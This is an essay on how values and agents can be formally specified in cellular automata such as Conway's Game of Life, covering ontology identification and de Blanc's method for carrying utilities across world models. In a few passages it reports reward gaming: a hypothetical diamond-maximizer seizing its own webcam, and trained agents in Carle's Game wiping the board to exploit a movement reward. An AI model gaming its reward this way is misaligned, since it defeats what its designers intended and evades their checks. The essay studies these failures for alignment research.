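# Specifying values and identifying agents in simple formal worlds such as cellular automata

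## Worlds made only of cells, and why they are used to study values

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update together in discrete time steps according to a fixed rule. John von Neumann designed the first one in the mid-twentieth century, with 29 states per cell, to find out whether a machine could build copies of itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, scientists have since used them to model fluids, magnets and the growth of cities, and philosophers have treated them as miniature universes in arguments about emergence and free will.

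A smaller group of writers uses these worlds to think about values. A statement of what would make a world better has to refer to things such as people, happiness or forests. So does a machine's goal, if it concerns the world and not just the machine's own sensor readings. In ordinary life we seem able to refer to these things without defining them, but in a world made only of cells we have to define them, because the law of that world contains no term for an agent or for anything an agent might want. Much of the work on this problem comes from agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how their goals relate to the world.

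### A world as a triple

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to write preference utilitarianism as a formula about physics. This ethical theory ranks worlds by the total satisfaction of the preferences of everyone in them. He modeled physics as a triple $(C, S, d)$, where $C$ is a countable set of cells and $S$ is a finite set of cell states. A world state is a function $s: C \to S$ that assigns a cell state to every cell, and $S^C$ is the set of all such functions. The update function $d: S^C \to S^C$ takes each world state to the next one.

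Everything else comes out of these three. A space is a finite subset of $C$. A structure is a function from a space to $S$: it picks out some cells and fixes the state of each. A history is a function $h: \mathbb{N} \to S^C$, one world state for every time step, and the history that unfolds from a starting state $s$ is

$$h_s(0) = s, \qquad h_s(n) = d(h_s(n-1)) \text{ for } n \ge 1.$$

A utility function here gives each history a real number that measures how good it is. Any sequence of world states counts as a history, so the function also gives numbers to lawless histories, which $d$ could not produce. In a lawful history, the starting state determines every later state.

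The usual textbook definition of a cellular automaton also requires a regular lattice and a rule under which a cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. Oesterheld drops both conditions and calls the result a "cellular system". This keeps his definitions short, but a bare set $C$ has no geometry, so "the same pattern, one cell to the right" has no meaning until someone adds a grid. This matters because much of what people find interesting in cellular automata is patterns that move.

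### The Game of Life

The best-known example, and the one that most of this literature has in mind, is the Game of Life, or Life, by the mathematician John Conway. Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. The cells form an infinite square grid, each cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. LifeWiki, in *Conway's Game of Life*, gives the rule in four clauses, which boil down to three:

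- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

In the triple, $C$ is the set of pairs of integers, $S$ has two members, and $d$ applies these clauses to all cells at once.

The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Here it is over four steps, on the same patch of sixteen cells each time, with O for a live cell:

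```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the leftmost cell of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cell at the left end of the second row and the one directly below the middle of the row of three each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come to life. The dead cell in the middle of the pattern has five, so it stays dead. Each later step also brings two deaths and two births. At step 2 the pattern is a mirror image of the starting one, moved down a row. At step 4 it has its original shape again, one cell lower and one cell further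 right.

None of the five initially live cells stays live through all four steps. By Oesterheld's definition, the glider at step 0 and the glider at step 4 are different structures because they occupy different cells. So the glider persists only as a shape, and the rule contains nothing about shapes. LifeWiki's *Glider* credits Richard Guy with discovering it in the autumn of 1969, when he was tracking another pattern by hand and noticed a piece that seemed to walk across the board.

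Enthusiasts have since catalogued a great many patterns, including still lifes, glider guns and eaters. A still life is a pattern that does not change. The smallest familiar one is the block, four live cells in a square, each with three live neighbours. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Conway had conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever and offered 50 dollars for a proof or a disproof. A team at MIT led by Bill Gosper won the prize in November 1970 with a gun that emits its first glider at the fifteenth step and another every thirty steps after that. An eater is a still life that destroys patterns that run into it and then recovers. The most common eater, described in LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, has seven cells and returns to its original form four steps after a glider hits it. One placed in the path of the gliders from Gosper's gun will absorb them all.

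Parts like these can be used to build a computer. In 1982, Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy published a proof that patterns in Life can store data, carry signals along wires in time with a clock, and act as logic gates. Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine on the grid. Life can therefore run any computation. If running the right program is enough to be an agent, then some starting states of Life contain agents. Conway thought that a large enough random grid would probably produce intelligent, self-reproducing animals eventually, though that is a guess.

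Universality also means that no general algorithm can decide whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out. So even for a value as simple as "it is bad if every cell ends up dead", someone who knows the law perfectly and sees every cell has no general method for telling which starting states are bad.

### Agents given in advance, and agents that have to be found

The problem of finding an agent among the cells doesn't arise in most theories of rational choice, because they take the agent as given. They use a dualist model, in which agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this model with Alexei, who plays a video game. He acts on the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he chooses well by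 finding the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not be part of any world it considers. No pattern in Life could be AIXI either, since a finite pattern in Life can only do what a computer can do.

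Alexei's counterpart is Emmy, an embedded agent, made of the same stuff as her world and subject to the same laws. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which her position differs from his, all of which can be understood in terms of patterns in Life. First, she has no well-defined input and output channels. When a glider hits a pattern, the same update rule applies whether an observer would call the collision a message or an injury. Second, she is smaller than her world, and a finite pattern can't hold a cell-by-cell map of an infinite grid. Third, she can reason about and alter herself. Fourth, her parts are ordinary parts of the environment, which other parts can break. Even what it means for her to choose is unclear, because her action is one more fact about the world, and in Life the starting state already determines it.

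In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares similarly describes the corresponding task for a learner as inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains and computes the agent.

Oesterheld comes to the same gap from ethics. Formal utilitarianism as economists write it, following John Harsanyi, adds up utilities $U_n$ over a list of agents, and both the list and the functions $U_n$ are inputs. That works for economics, where nobody doubts who the consumers are. It leaves two questions open in a physical world: which objects count, and what is the utility function of an object? The sixteen-cell patch in the diagram above already contains 65,535 non-empty sets of cells at each time step. Any of them is a space in Oesterheld's sense, and the rule does not favour one over another. (His own answer, in brief, is to consider them all and to use Bayes' theorem to infer what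 each structure might be for.)

### Ontologies, and values that survive a change of ontology

The two problems are finding the agents and choosing the terms in which anyone, inside the world or outside it, writes down what is good.

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of states or objects in terms of which a model describes the world. The base level of Life is its description in terms of cells and the update rule. People who watch Life on a screen mostly describe the same grid with a different ontology, one that includes gliders, guns and eaters, and they predict well with it. Even the base level can be represented in more than one way. LifeWiki mentions programs that store the grid as a two-dimensional array of zeros and ones, and others that store a list of the live cells' coordinates. Suppose a programmer working with the array defines the value of a state as the number of entries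 equal to 1. If the same code were run on the list, it would count how often 1 appears as a coordinate, so the goal would become nonsense even though neither the world nor the code had changed.

Ontology identification is the problem of linking a goal to the right things in a model of the world whose form was not known when the goal was written. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes the problem as finding a goal that keeps optimizing the same external facts while the agent changes its representation of them. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the difficulty into two cases. With an unknown substrate, the programmers may be wrong about what the world ultimately consists of, as they would be if they defined diamond in terms of indivisible carbon atoms. With an unknown representation, they may know exactly what they want but not where to find it in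 the machine's model. The array and the list are a small example of the second case. An agent is in an ontological crisis when it has adopted a new model and discovers that its goal is not defined there.

The University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers a range of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. One family involves changes in how finely the model divides the world, such as the move from cells to gliders in the Game of Life. A method that handles that move may not also handle a change of file format.

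An ontology-independent value would be one that can be evaluated in any adequate model of the world, including models nobody had thought of when the value was written. "The number of live cells" comes close for the array and the list, once someone supplies the translation. It works less well in a model that contains only gliders and eaters, because such a model may not record how many cells each of them occupies. Every value is written in some ontology, so any independence it has must come from a rule for finding its objects in other ontologies.

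A commenter on Arbital's page called the problem an artifact of the toy example. Diamond is so precisely defined, the commenter argued, that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real systems. A machine that had learned what a word refers to could presumably learn it again under new physics by the same means. The commenter granted that getting an agent to care about things in the world, and not only about its perceptions, is a real problem of some kind. The warning about toy examples applies even more to cellular automata, because a grid of ones and zeros is more precisely defined than diamond, and it is very easy to write a value for Life that works only because the author could see the cells.

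### What the toy world is for

A grid that contains only the gun and the eater raises four questions that a theory of values has to settle for a world of cells. The first is what, if anything, is valuable there, which might be live cells, gliders, or the fact that the arrangement goes on forever. The second is whether any of it is an agent and, if so, which cells belong to that agent. The eater might be one, because it is disturbed every thirty steps and restores itself each time, but it is also just seven cells that would otherwise never change. The third is what the cells compute. The gun fires at regular intervals, so it could serve as a clock or as one component of something much larger. The fourth is what the eater wants. It might want to stay intact or to clear the grid of gliders, or the question may have no answer for an object so simple.

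In our own world, the same questions are complicated by ignorance of physics and neuroscience, and by strong feelings about particular creatures. In Life, all the facts are known, so people who disagree about the eater must disagree about definitions or values. Life also weakens the feelings. Oesterheld counts this as a benefit, because cellular automata free us from intuitions that we formed for our own living situation and force us to write down whatever is left. He illustrates this with a picture of a large Life pattern, which is hard to feel anything for. He also notes that some physicists and computer scientists have proposed cellular automata as models of our actual universe, but his method doesn't depend on their being right.

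This second benefit may be limited, because the usual vocabulary brings back much of the biology that the grid was supposed to keep out. Cells "live" and "die", and eaters "eat". A reader who finds the eater faintly purposeful might not have done so if it were called a "seven-cell still life".

These toy worlds also simplify in several ways. Oesterheld assumes the world is deterministic, mainly for convenience. He expects his approach to carry over to probabilistic worlds, though he finds those harder to define. Time and space are discrete, and in Life every cell follows the same rule and updates at the same time. Mathematicians have relaxed each of these conditions, using probabilistic rules, cells that update at different times, rules that differ between cells, and continuous cell states, so none of them is essential to a cellular automaton.

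Different states in Life can also lead to the same next state. The textbook *Conway's Game of Life* (Johnston and Greene, 2022) shows several patterns that all turn into a block after one step. Three live cells in an L shape become a block, for example, and a block stays a block. After that step the two worlds are identical forever, and their cells can't be used to work out which pattern each started from. From then on, a utility function over histories can still rank one world above the other, but a utility function over present states cannot.

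The most serious omission is the position of the observer. The theorist sees the whole grid and knows the rule, but an agent inside it would have neither advantage and would have to build its model from whatever gliders reached it. Oesterheld acknowledges that to apply his formula to the real world, one would first have to translate it into our physics and would need complete information at the level of particles. The formula is incomputable even for a simulated automaton, where that information is available.

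## Writing a value directly over cells, patterns and histories

Someone who knows the base level of a toy world can write a value as a program that reads the grid and returns a number. The program may read single cells, patterns of cells, or the whole history of the world. In the Game of Life, we can work out by hand what each kind of program would reward, which is often not what its author intended.

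### Counting live cells

The simplest program adds up the live cells. With 1 for live and 0 for dead, the value of a state $s$ is

$$U_{\text{cells}}(s) = \sum_{c \in C} s(c).$$

This sum can be infinite on an infinite grid, so people who use it in practice keep to a finite board. For example, *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) turns Life into a game by giving a player some actions and counting the live cells at each step as the score. The player can aim for either the highest possible score or a score of zero, and the rule of Life is compatible with both aims.

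Earle (2020), in *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, trained neural networks to increase the number of live cells. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of starting live. At every step the network chose one cell to bring to life, the rule ran once, and the network received the live-cell count as its reward. The trained networks mostly worked around the chaos already on the board and filled the rest with branching paths of cells that never change. Earle wondered whether it would be better to build something that bursts into growth and fills the board faster than one cell at a time.

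If the value is the number of live cells, a board that never changes can score highly. One such board is filled with blocks, which are two-by-two squares of live cells, in rows and columns with a gap of one dead cell between them. Every live cell has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four, so the board never changes and four cells in nine stay live. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer ran random boards of 100 by 100 cells without intervening and found that those starting with between 15 and 60 percent of their cells live end up with about 2.9 percent. The frozen board therefore scores about fifteen times higher than an ordinary one. Anyone who finds the frozen board disappointing was using live cells as a stand-in for something else they wanted.

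### Counting gliders

Suppose we want gliders. A glider has two shapes, shown at steps 0 and 1 of the diagram in the previous section. Neither shape has any symmetry, so each can appear in eight orientations (four rotations and their mirror images), which makes sixteen patterns. We get the same number by counting four phases for each of the four diagonal directions in which a glider can travel.

Let $T$ be the set of these sixteen patterns, each written as a function $g$ from the nine offsets $\{-1,0,1\}^2$ to $\{0,1\}$. A state $s$ has a glider centred on cell $c$ if

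- some $g \in T$ satisfies $s(c+v) = g(v)$ for all nine offsets $v$, and
- $s(c+v) = 0$ for all sixteen offsets $v = (v_1, v_2)$ with $\max(|v_1|,|v_2|) = 2$.

The value $U_{\text{gliders}}(s)$ is the number of cells $c$ that meet both conditions. To compute it, a program slides a five-by-five window over the board and checks for a glider in the inner box and a ring of sixteen dead cells around it. Requiring the ring keeps the program from counting glider-shaped parts of larger clumps of live cells. A board with a single glider and no other live cells has a value of 1 at every step.

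This looks like a complete definition, but it goes wrong in crowded places. Put a single extra live cell diagonally next to the upper left corner of the box at step 0. The extra cell has no live neighbours, so it dies, and the glider moves on exactly as it would have done alone. Yet the score is 0 at step 0, because one ring cell is live, and 1 at step 1. Three of the sixteen ring cells touch none of the glider's live cells, and this was one of them. Beer leaves those three out and requires five live and seventeen dead cells. On a random board where each cell is live with probability $p$, the expected number of gliders per cell is then

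$$16\,p^5(1-p)^{17},$$

while the full ring changes the exponent 17 to 20. Beer's formula has its peak at $p = 5/22$, or about 0.23. At that density a board of 100 by 100 cells contains about 1.2 gliders by Beer's definition and about 0.56 by the one with the full ring. The three cells look like a technicality, and they decide whether more than half of these gliders exist.

Two gliders can also be too close together for the program to find both. If both are in the step-0 phase and one sits corner to corner behind the other, the rear glider has a live cell in the front one's ring, so the program finds only one, although both are gliders by Beer's definition.

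The opposite error is to count a glider that is about to be destroyed. Here a stray live cell lies just outside the ring, two cells below the middle of the row of three:

```
step 0    step 1
. O .     . . .
. . O     O . O
O O O     . O O
. . .     O . O
. O .     . . .
```

At step 0 both conditions hold and the score is 1. Normally the cell below the middle of the row would come to life, but the stray cell gives it a fourth live neighbour, so it stays dead and the cells on either side of it come to life instead. The result has six live cells and is no longer a glider.

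In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul calculated how often a glider's surroundings let it survive one step. They considered every possible arrangement of a glider and the two layers of cells around it. The glider is still there one step later in 183,360,743,800,832 arrangements, or about 0.13 percent, and gone in the other 143,876,619,822,432,256. The percentage weights every arrangement equally, so the typical surroundings are about half full of live cells. Gliders do far better on a sparse board. A program could look further ahead by reading a wider window, since no influence in Life travels faster than one cell per step. But reading a window of fixed width can't guarantee that a glider on an infinite grid will last forever.

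It's less clear what to say about gliders that work as signals. LifeWiki mentions that they can transmit information over long distances, and builders of computers in Life use them for this. Suppose a machine represents 1 by a glider and 0 by a gap. A stream that carries the number 255 in eight binary digits contains eight gliders, and one that carries 128 contains only one. Our value would prefer the machine to work with numbers that have many ones in them. The program has identified every glider correctly here. If the preference seems absurd, that is because we care about the machine, or about free-flying gliders, and wrote down neither. (If the machine is running a simulation of Life, the gliders in the simulation don't count at all.)

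One could try to describe gliders by what they do instead of by a list of shapes. Such a description might also work under other rules, where the shapes are different. *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) provides a simulator for all 262,144 rules of the same general type as Life. It includes a reward for moving patterns, which measures how far the centre of mass of the live cells shifts from one step to the next. Learning agents can change cells inside a central region of the board. The reward treats all live cells in that region as lying at its exact centre, so the measured centre of mass jumps when a pattern leaves the region.

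One kind of agent could set cells only at the first step. With a bonus for novelty, it discovered starting patterns that produce gliders under a rule called Morley. Two other kinds could intervene at every step and did not need gliders. They sent out lines of live cells from the edge of the region, or kept cells flickering just outside it. One of them also learned to wipe the whole board, which moves the centre of mass back to the middle at once. Wiping the board and sending out lines together earned up to ten times the reward of an ordinary Life glider. Davis calls these strategies "frustratingly unintended". They arose partly from how the reward treated the central region, but the measure is flawed even without an agent, because two gliders that fly off in opposite directions barely move the centre of mass.

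### States or histories

Both counts above assign a number to a single state, so someone has to choose when to apply them, and that choice can change the result greatly. When Beer started boards at random with 20 to 60 percent of cells live, the density of gliders rose quickly, peaked at around step 60, and then fell slowly over several thousand steps, nearly reaching zero by step 5,000. Almost all the gliders present by chance at step 0 perished immediately, and the later increase came from new ones.

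A utility function over histories can take all of this into account, for instance by adding up the counts:

$$U(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U_{\text{gliders}}(h(t)).$$

A value over histories can also express things that no function of a single state can. It can penalise repetition, since a state alone doesn't show whether it has occurred before. It can rank one glider that travels for a hundred steps above a hundred gliders that last one step each, although the two score the same under the plain sum. This ranking requires a rule for when a glider at one step is the same individual as a glider at the next. Beer's rule is that the later glider must lie entirely within the area that the earlier one could have influenced.

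Over infinite time, however, a lone glider on an empty infinite grid has an infinite total, because it adds 1 to the sum at every step. Two gliders that fly apart also have an infinite total, as does a glider gun. The totals therefore don't rank two gliders above one, although someone who wants gliders would surely prefer two.

Oesterheld mentions two ways around this. The first is to restrict utilities to a bounded interval such as [0, 1], which rules out infinite utility by definition but leaves open how to map the gliders to a value in that interval. The second is to compare two histories term by term and then sum the differences. Oesterheld proposes this for a sum over all agents, but it works for gliders too. A history with two gliders scores 1 more at every step than a history with one, so the summed differences favour the history with two.

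Sometimes the differences don't settle. The beacon is a pattern that alternates between eight live cells and six:

```
O O . .     O O . .
O O . .     O . . .
. . O O     . . . O
. . O O     . . O O
```

Suppose two worlds each contain one beacon, which starts with eight live cells in the first world and six in the second, and we value each world at each step by its number of live cells. The differences in value are 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, so their running total alternates between 2 and 0 forever. Oesterheld would call such histories incomparable, or perhaps about equally good. The order of the terms can also matter, since Riemann proved that some convergent series can be made to add up to any number by rearranging their terms. Time steps have a natural order to sum in, but the cells of an infinite grid don't.

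Economists would probably use discounting, which multiplies the count at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a lone glider is worth 100, and Gosper's gun is worth about 330 if each glider counts from the moment the gun emits it. These totals are finite and in a sensible order, but a glider at step 1,000 has less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a glider at step 0, and nothing about gliders justifies that. A long-run average avoids favouring the early steps, and it gives both beacons a 7. But it gives zero to a world that is full of gliders for a million steps and then empties, the same score as a world that never had any.

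A program can't evaluate every value defined over an infinite history, because it must give its answer after reading only finitely many steps. For example, it can't compute "good if a glider ever appears, bad otherwise", because as long as none has appeared, one still might. It can approximate a discounted sum, at least when the counts don't grow too fast, since later steps can change the result only slightly. On a finite board, a program can in principle evaluate the whole history. There are finitely many states, so an undisturbed history must eventually loop, and a program that has found the loop can work out the rest. But even a board of ten by ten cells has about $10^{30}$ states, so finding the loop could take too long in practice.

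### What flourishing would look like

In 2020 a user of the LessWrong forum was thinking of designing a learning environment based on Life, in which an agent could change some cells at every step. The agent's behaviour would depend on the reward, and none of the simple rewards seemed right. So the user asked: *What would flourishing look like in Conway's Game of Life?*

The first candidate was total life. Gosper's glider gun adds five live cells every thirty steps, so the count grows without limit if nothing gets in the way of the gliders. The gun produces a single file of identical gliders crossing empty space, which the user compared to lonely travellers. The user also wanted a finite memory, and on a finite board the gliders would run out of room. The second candidate, the highest density of live cells, might lead to a board full of stripes, which the user found as uninspiring as people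 being used as batteries in *The Matrix*. A penalty for static life would exclude still lifes but not oscillators. The user pointed to an oscillator that repeats only every 177 steps and mentioned another with a period of 312.

The user then asked readers to imagine that each cell stood for a small unit of sentience, such as a person, a family or a planet. One respondent argued that a cell in Life is more like an atom, and that in real life we care about larger patterns of atoms that do particular things, not about getting atoms to move around. The same respondent was unsure whether a loop of a billion flourishing lives is better than a billion such lives that happen once and end. If a cell did have to be the smallest unit of value, the respondent suggested maximizing the number of different states that a finite board goes through before it starts to loop. Another respondent proposed a similar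 score, the number of distinct states within a fixed time.

This rules out the frozen board and any short cycle, but it is rather easy to satisfy. Suppose the two oscillators from the question are on the same board, far enough apart that they never touch. One repeats every 177 steps and the other every 312, so the whole board repeats only after 18,408 steps, the least common multiple of the two periods. Nobody would say that two oscillators that never interact are a hundred times more interesting than one of them. The score counts every difference between states equally, including differences only in the timing of one oscillator relative to the other.

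Daniel Kokotajlo's answer, which he admitted was inelegant, was to list at least ten kinds of structure that you consider good, such as gliders and glider guns, and multiply together the number and duration of each kind, on a large but finite board and over a large but finite time. Multiplying rewards variety. If there is room for a hundred objects of ten kinds, all equally long-lived, then ten of each gives $10^{10}$, while ninety-one of one kind and one of each other kind gives only 91. If any kind is missing, the score is zero. Kokotajlo recognized that somebody might try to pack a board densely with the listed structures, but he doubted that such a board could be built. He also defended the clumsiness of the list, arguing that flourishing shouldn't be simple to specify in the real world, so there is no reason to expect it to be simple in Life.

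The user objected that the list would limit diversity to shapes already known to be interesting, when the hope was for the agent to discover new ones. Searching the whole board for every listed pattern at every step might also take too much computation, to which Kokotajlo replied that the program could check random samples. Other participants wanted to add bad structures to the list, and one felt that guns were more valuable than gliders but wouldn't want a universe tiled with either. Kokotajlo agreed and changed the formula so that each kind of structure would count only once, however many copies there were, or would earn points equal to the logarithm of the number of copies. He said he would most like the agent to end up building a pattern that spirals outward forever and fills the void with endlessly diverse oscillating structures, preferably without ever producing the bad ones, but neither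 of his formulas specifies this goal.

The remaining answers were brief. One suggested the boundary between order and chaos, and the user replied that Life already seemed to have this property and asked how to formalise it. Another mentioned friends who had tried, without clear results, to train a game-playing program on a two-player version of Life. A commenter pointed to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), an environment built on Life that tests whether an agent can learn not to disrupt its surroundings when nobody has told it not to. The user thought it was worth a look but didn't quite address the question.

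Everyone in the thread could look up the exact rule, and on a finite board a program could compute nearly every score they proposed. They still had to decide how much a second copy is worth, whether a loop is worse than a life that ends, and which shapes belong on the list, because the rule doesn't settle these questions. One participant worried that maximum variation would produce something boring and disordered, but stopped worrying after playing with Life for a while. Playing taught this person what the score would lead to, but their dislike of boring, disordered boards didn't come from the game.

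## Carrying a value over to a new model of the world

The people who wrote the values in the previous section could see the cells and knew that nothing lay beneath them. An agent that learns about its world from the inside cannot be sure that its model is complete, so it may eventually face an ontological crisis, in which it has to carry its values over to a new model. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of believers who lose their faith in God and have to rebuild their preferences to fit a new picture of the world. The problem is more literal for a machine with a utility function, because the function takes states of the old model as input and the new model has different states.

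### Diamonds in a world without basic atoms

Arbital describes an example meant to be as easy as possible, in which the goal is for a machine with vast computing power to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition avoids arguments about what is good and leaves only the task of connecting it to the machine's model of the world.

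AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Each program predicts the machine's next inputs, for instance from a webcam. The designers know what those predictions mean, but they have no general method for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program, even one that contains a model of every atom. Arbital's extreme example is a program that predicts well because it simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then gets that civilization to make the predictions. To learn how much diamond there is, someone would have to find the civilization and decode its thoughts, which might not include that information.

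The designers could instead reward the machine for pictures of diamonds, but then it would do best by taking over the webcam and showing itself pictures. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out one advantage of goals defined over percepts, the agent's own inputs. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe, so these goals never go through an ontological crisis. De Blanc still rejects them, because people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. He would rather put what the builders care about directly into the utility function.

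Arbital's next attempt, AIXI-atomic, restricts the hypotheses the machine can consider. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the machine consider only simulated universes of classical atoms, in which a carbon atom is represented by the integer 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. In every hypothesis, the program can then count the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

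This works until the machine sees the results of experiments in quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a proton, so the simplest atomic universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The machine concludes that it lives in such a universe and tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer. It's not obvious what that would lead it to do in our world.

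According to Arbital, a machine that believed in quarks but didn't care about anything made of them would behave in exactly the same way. We can check this with one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the universe consists of quarks, and let $c$ be the constant utility of all such universes. If the machine's actions don't affect $p$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = p\,c + (1-p)\,E[U \mid a, \text{ atoms are basic}].$$

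The first term is the same for every action, so the machine's choice depends only on what its actions do in universes with basic atoms, however improbable those universes are.

The same could happen to an agent that considered only Life grids and wanted gliders. Life can run any computation, so some starting pattern could produce any observations that a program could. In a world with quite different laws, the agent could conclude that a computer in Life was simulating its surroundings, and it would want gliders in the grid outside that computer.

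Programming in today's physics only postpones the failure until the next discovery, and people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. The machine could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to identify them in its new model, which raises the same problem if its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms.

We would like the machine to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and go on making diamond. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* generalizes it into the norm that discoveries about what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. For example, someone who valued subjective experience should go on valuing it after learning that people have parts.

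The default doesn't cover every case. A carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before nuclear physics has no clause about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We are used to whole human minds, and a chimpanzee has only some of their parts. Any rule that redefines "carbon" or "person" in terms of parts also determines how these cases are classified, even if nobody intended it to.

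A more promising approach, according to Arbital, is to restrict the machine to a rich but readable language of hypotheses, such as networks of causes and effects. A program could then search the winning hypothesis for things that fit a description of carbon and have four similar neighbours in a tetrahedral arrangement, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The designers could repeat the search whenever the model changed. Arbital states that no candidate formula for rebinding is known, but De Blanc's paper contains one for much smaller worlds.

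### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc considers finite state models with $n$ hidden states. At each time step, the agent sends a motor symbol, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The probability of each new state depends on the motor symbol and the previous state, while the probability of each sensor symbol depends only on the current state.

Each motor symbol $x$ has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent does $x$ in state $j$. Column $j$ of the output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol in state $j$. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same motor and sensor symbols because these belong to the agent's body. So de Blanc uses percepts as a shared reference for comparing the models, although he refuses to define goals over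 them.

The translation goes backwards, from new states to old ones. If every new state has an old counterpart, the agent can give it the counterpart's utility. Exact counterparts may not exist, so de Blanc uses a stochastic map $\varphi$, a matrix whose column $j$ spreads new state $j$ over the old states as a probability distribution. The new utility is then an average of old utilities:

$$u_1(j) = \sum_i u_0(i)\,\varphi_{ij}.$$

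De Blanc wants $\varphi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the labels, $\varphi$ should match them up exactly. If they are nearly isomorphic, the match should be nearly exact. He expects the models to be similar because they describe the same reality.

He also looks for a map from old states to new ones. He calls it $\varphi^{-1}$, but it need not be a true inverse, so $\psi$ is a safer name. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. The old model predicts the effect of action $x$ in the new one by translating the current state with $\varphi$, applying $T_0^x$, and translating the result back with $\psi$, so $\psi T_0^x \varphi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The sensor predictions should agree too, so $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$. In the other direction, $\varphi T_1^x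 \psi$ should be close to $T_0^x$, and $A_1\psi$ should be close to $A_0$.

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ an approximation to it, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

This is zero when $q$ equals $p$, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to what actually happens. With logarithms to base 2, an event that is certain to happen costs one bit if $q$ gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if $q$ gave it one quarter. If $q$ ruled it out, the cost is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, and he always treats $T$ and $A$ as the truth. The maps $\varphi$ and $\psi$ should minimize

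$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \| \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \| A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \| \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \| A_1 \psi).$$

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra matrix in both output terms, with dimensions that don't fit. His prose describes the terms as above.)

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader liked the idea of looking for near-isomorphisms but wondered why de Blanc had chosen this measure. The measure isn't symmetric, since $D(p\|q)$ and $D(q\|p)$ usually differ. The criterion treats the two models alike by translating in both directions, but de Blanc gives no argument for this measure over others.

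### The corridor with a fifth cell

In De Blanc's example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes is four cells long. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

Each column of $T_0^R$, the old model's matrix for moving right, has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 is in row 2 of the first column, row 3 of the second, and row 4 of the third. It is also in row 4 of the fourth column, because the wall stops the agent from moving past the fourth cell. The sensor matrix $A_0$ has one row for each of the three things the agent can see. Its second and third columns are identical because the two middle cells look the same.

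The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more cell in the middle. De Blanc started from random maps and improved them by small steps (hill-climbing). Different runs got stuck at different local optima. The best result of ten runs was the following pair of maps, with probabilities in brackets wherever a map divides a cell among several others:

| Cell | $\varphi$ sends this new cell to | $\psi$ sends this old cell to |
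|---|---|---|
| first | old cell 1 | new cell 1 |
| second | old cell 2 | new cell 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270) or 1 (0.014) |
| third | old cell 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | new cell 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283) or 1 (0.001) |
| fourth | old cell 3 | new cell 5 |
| fifth | old cell 4 | (no such old cell) |

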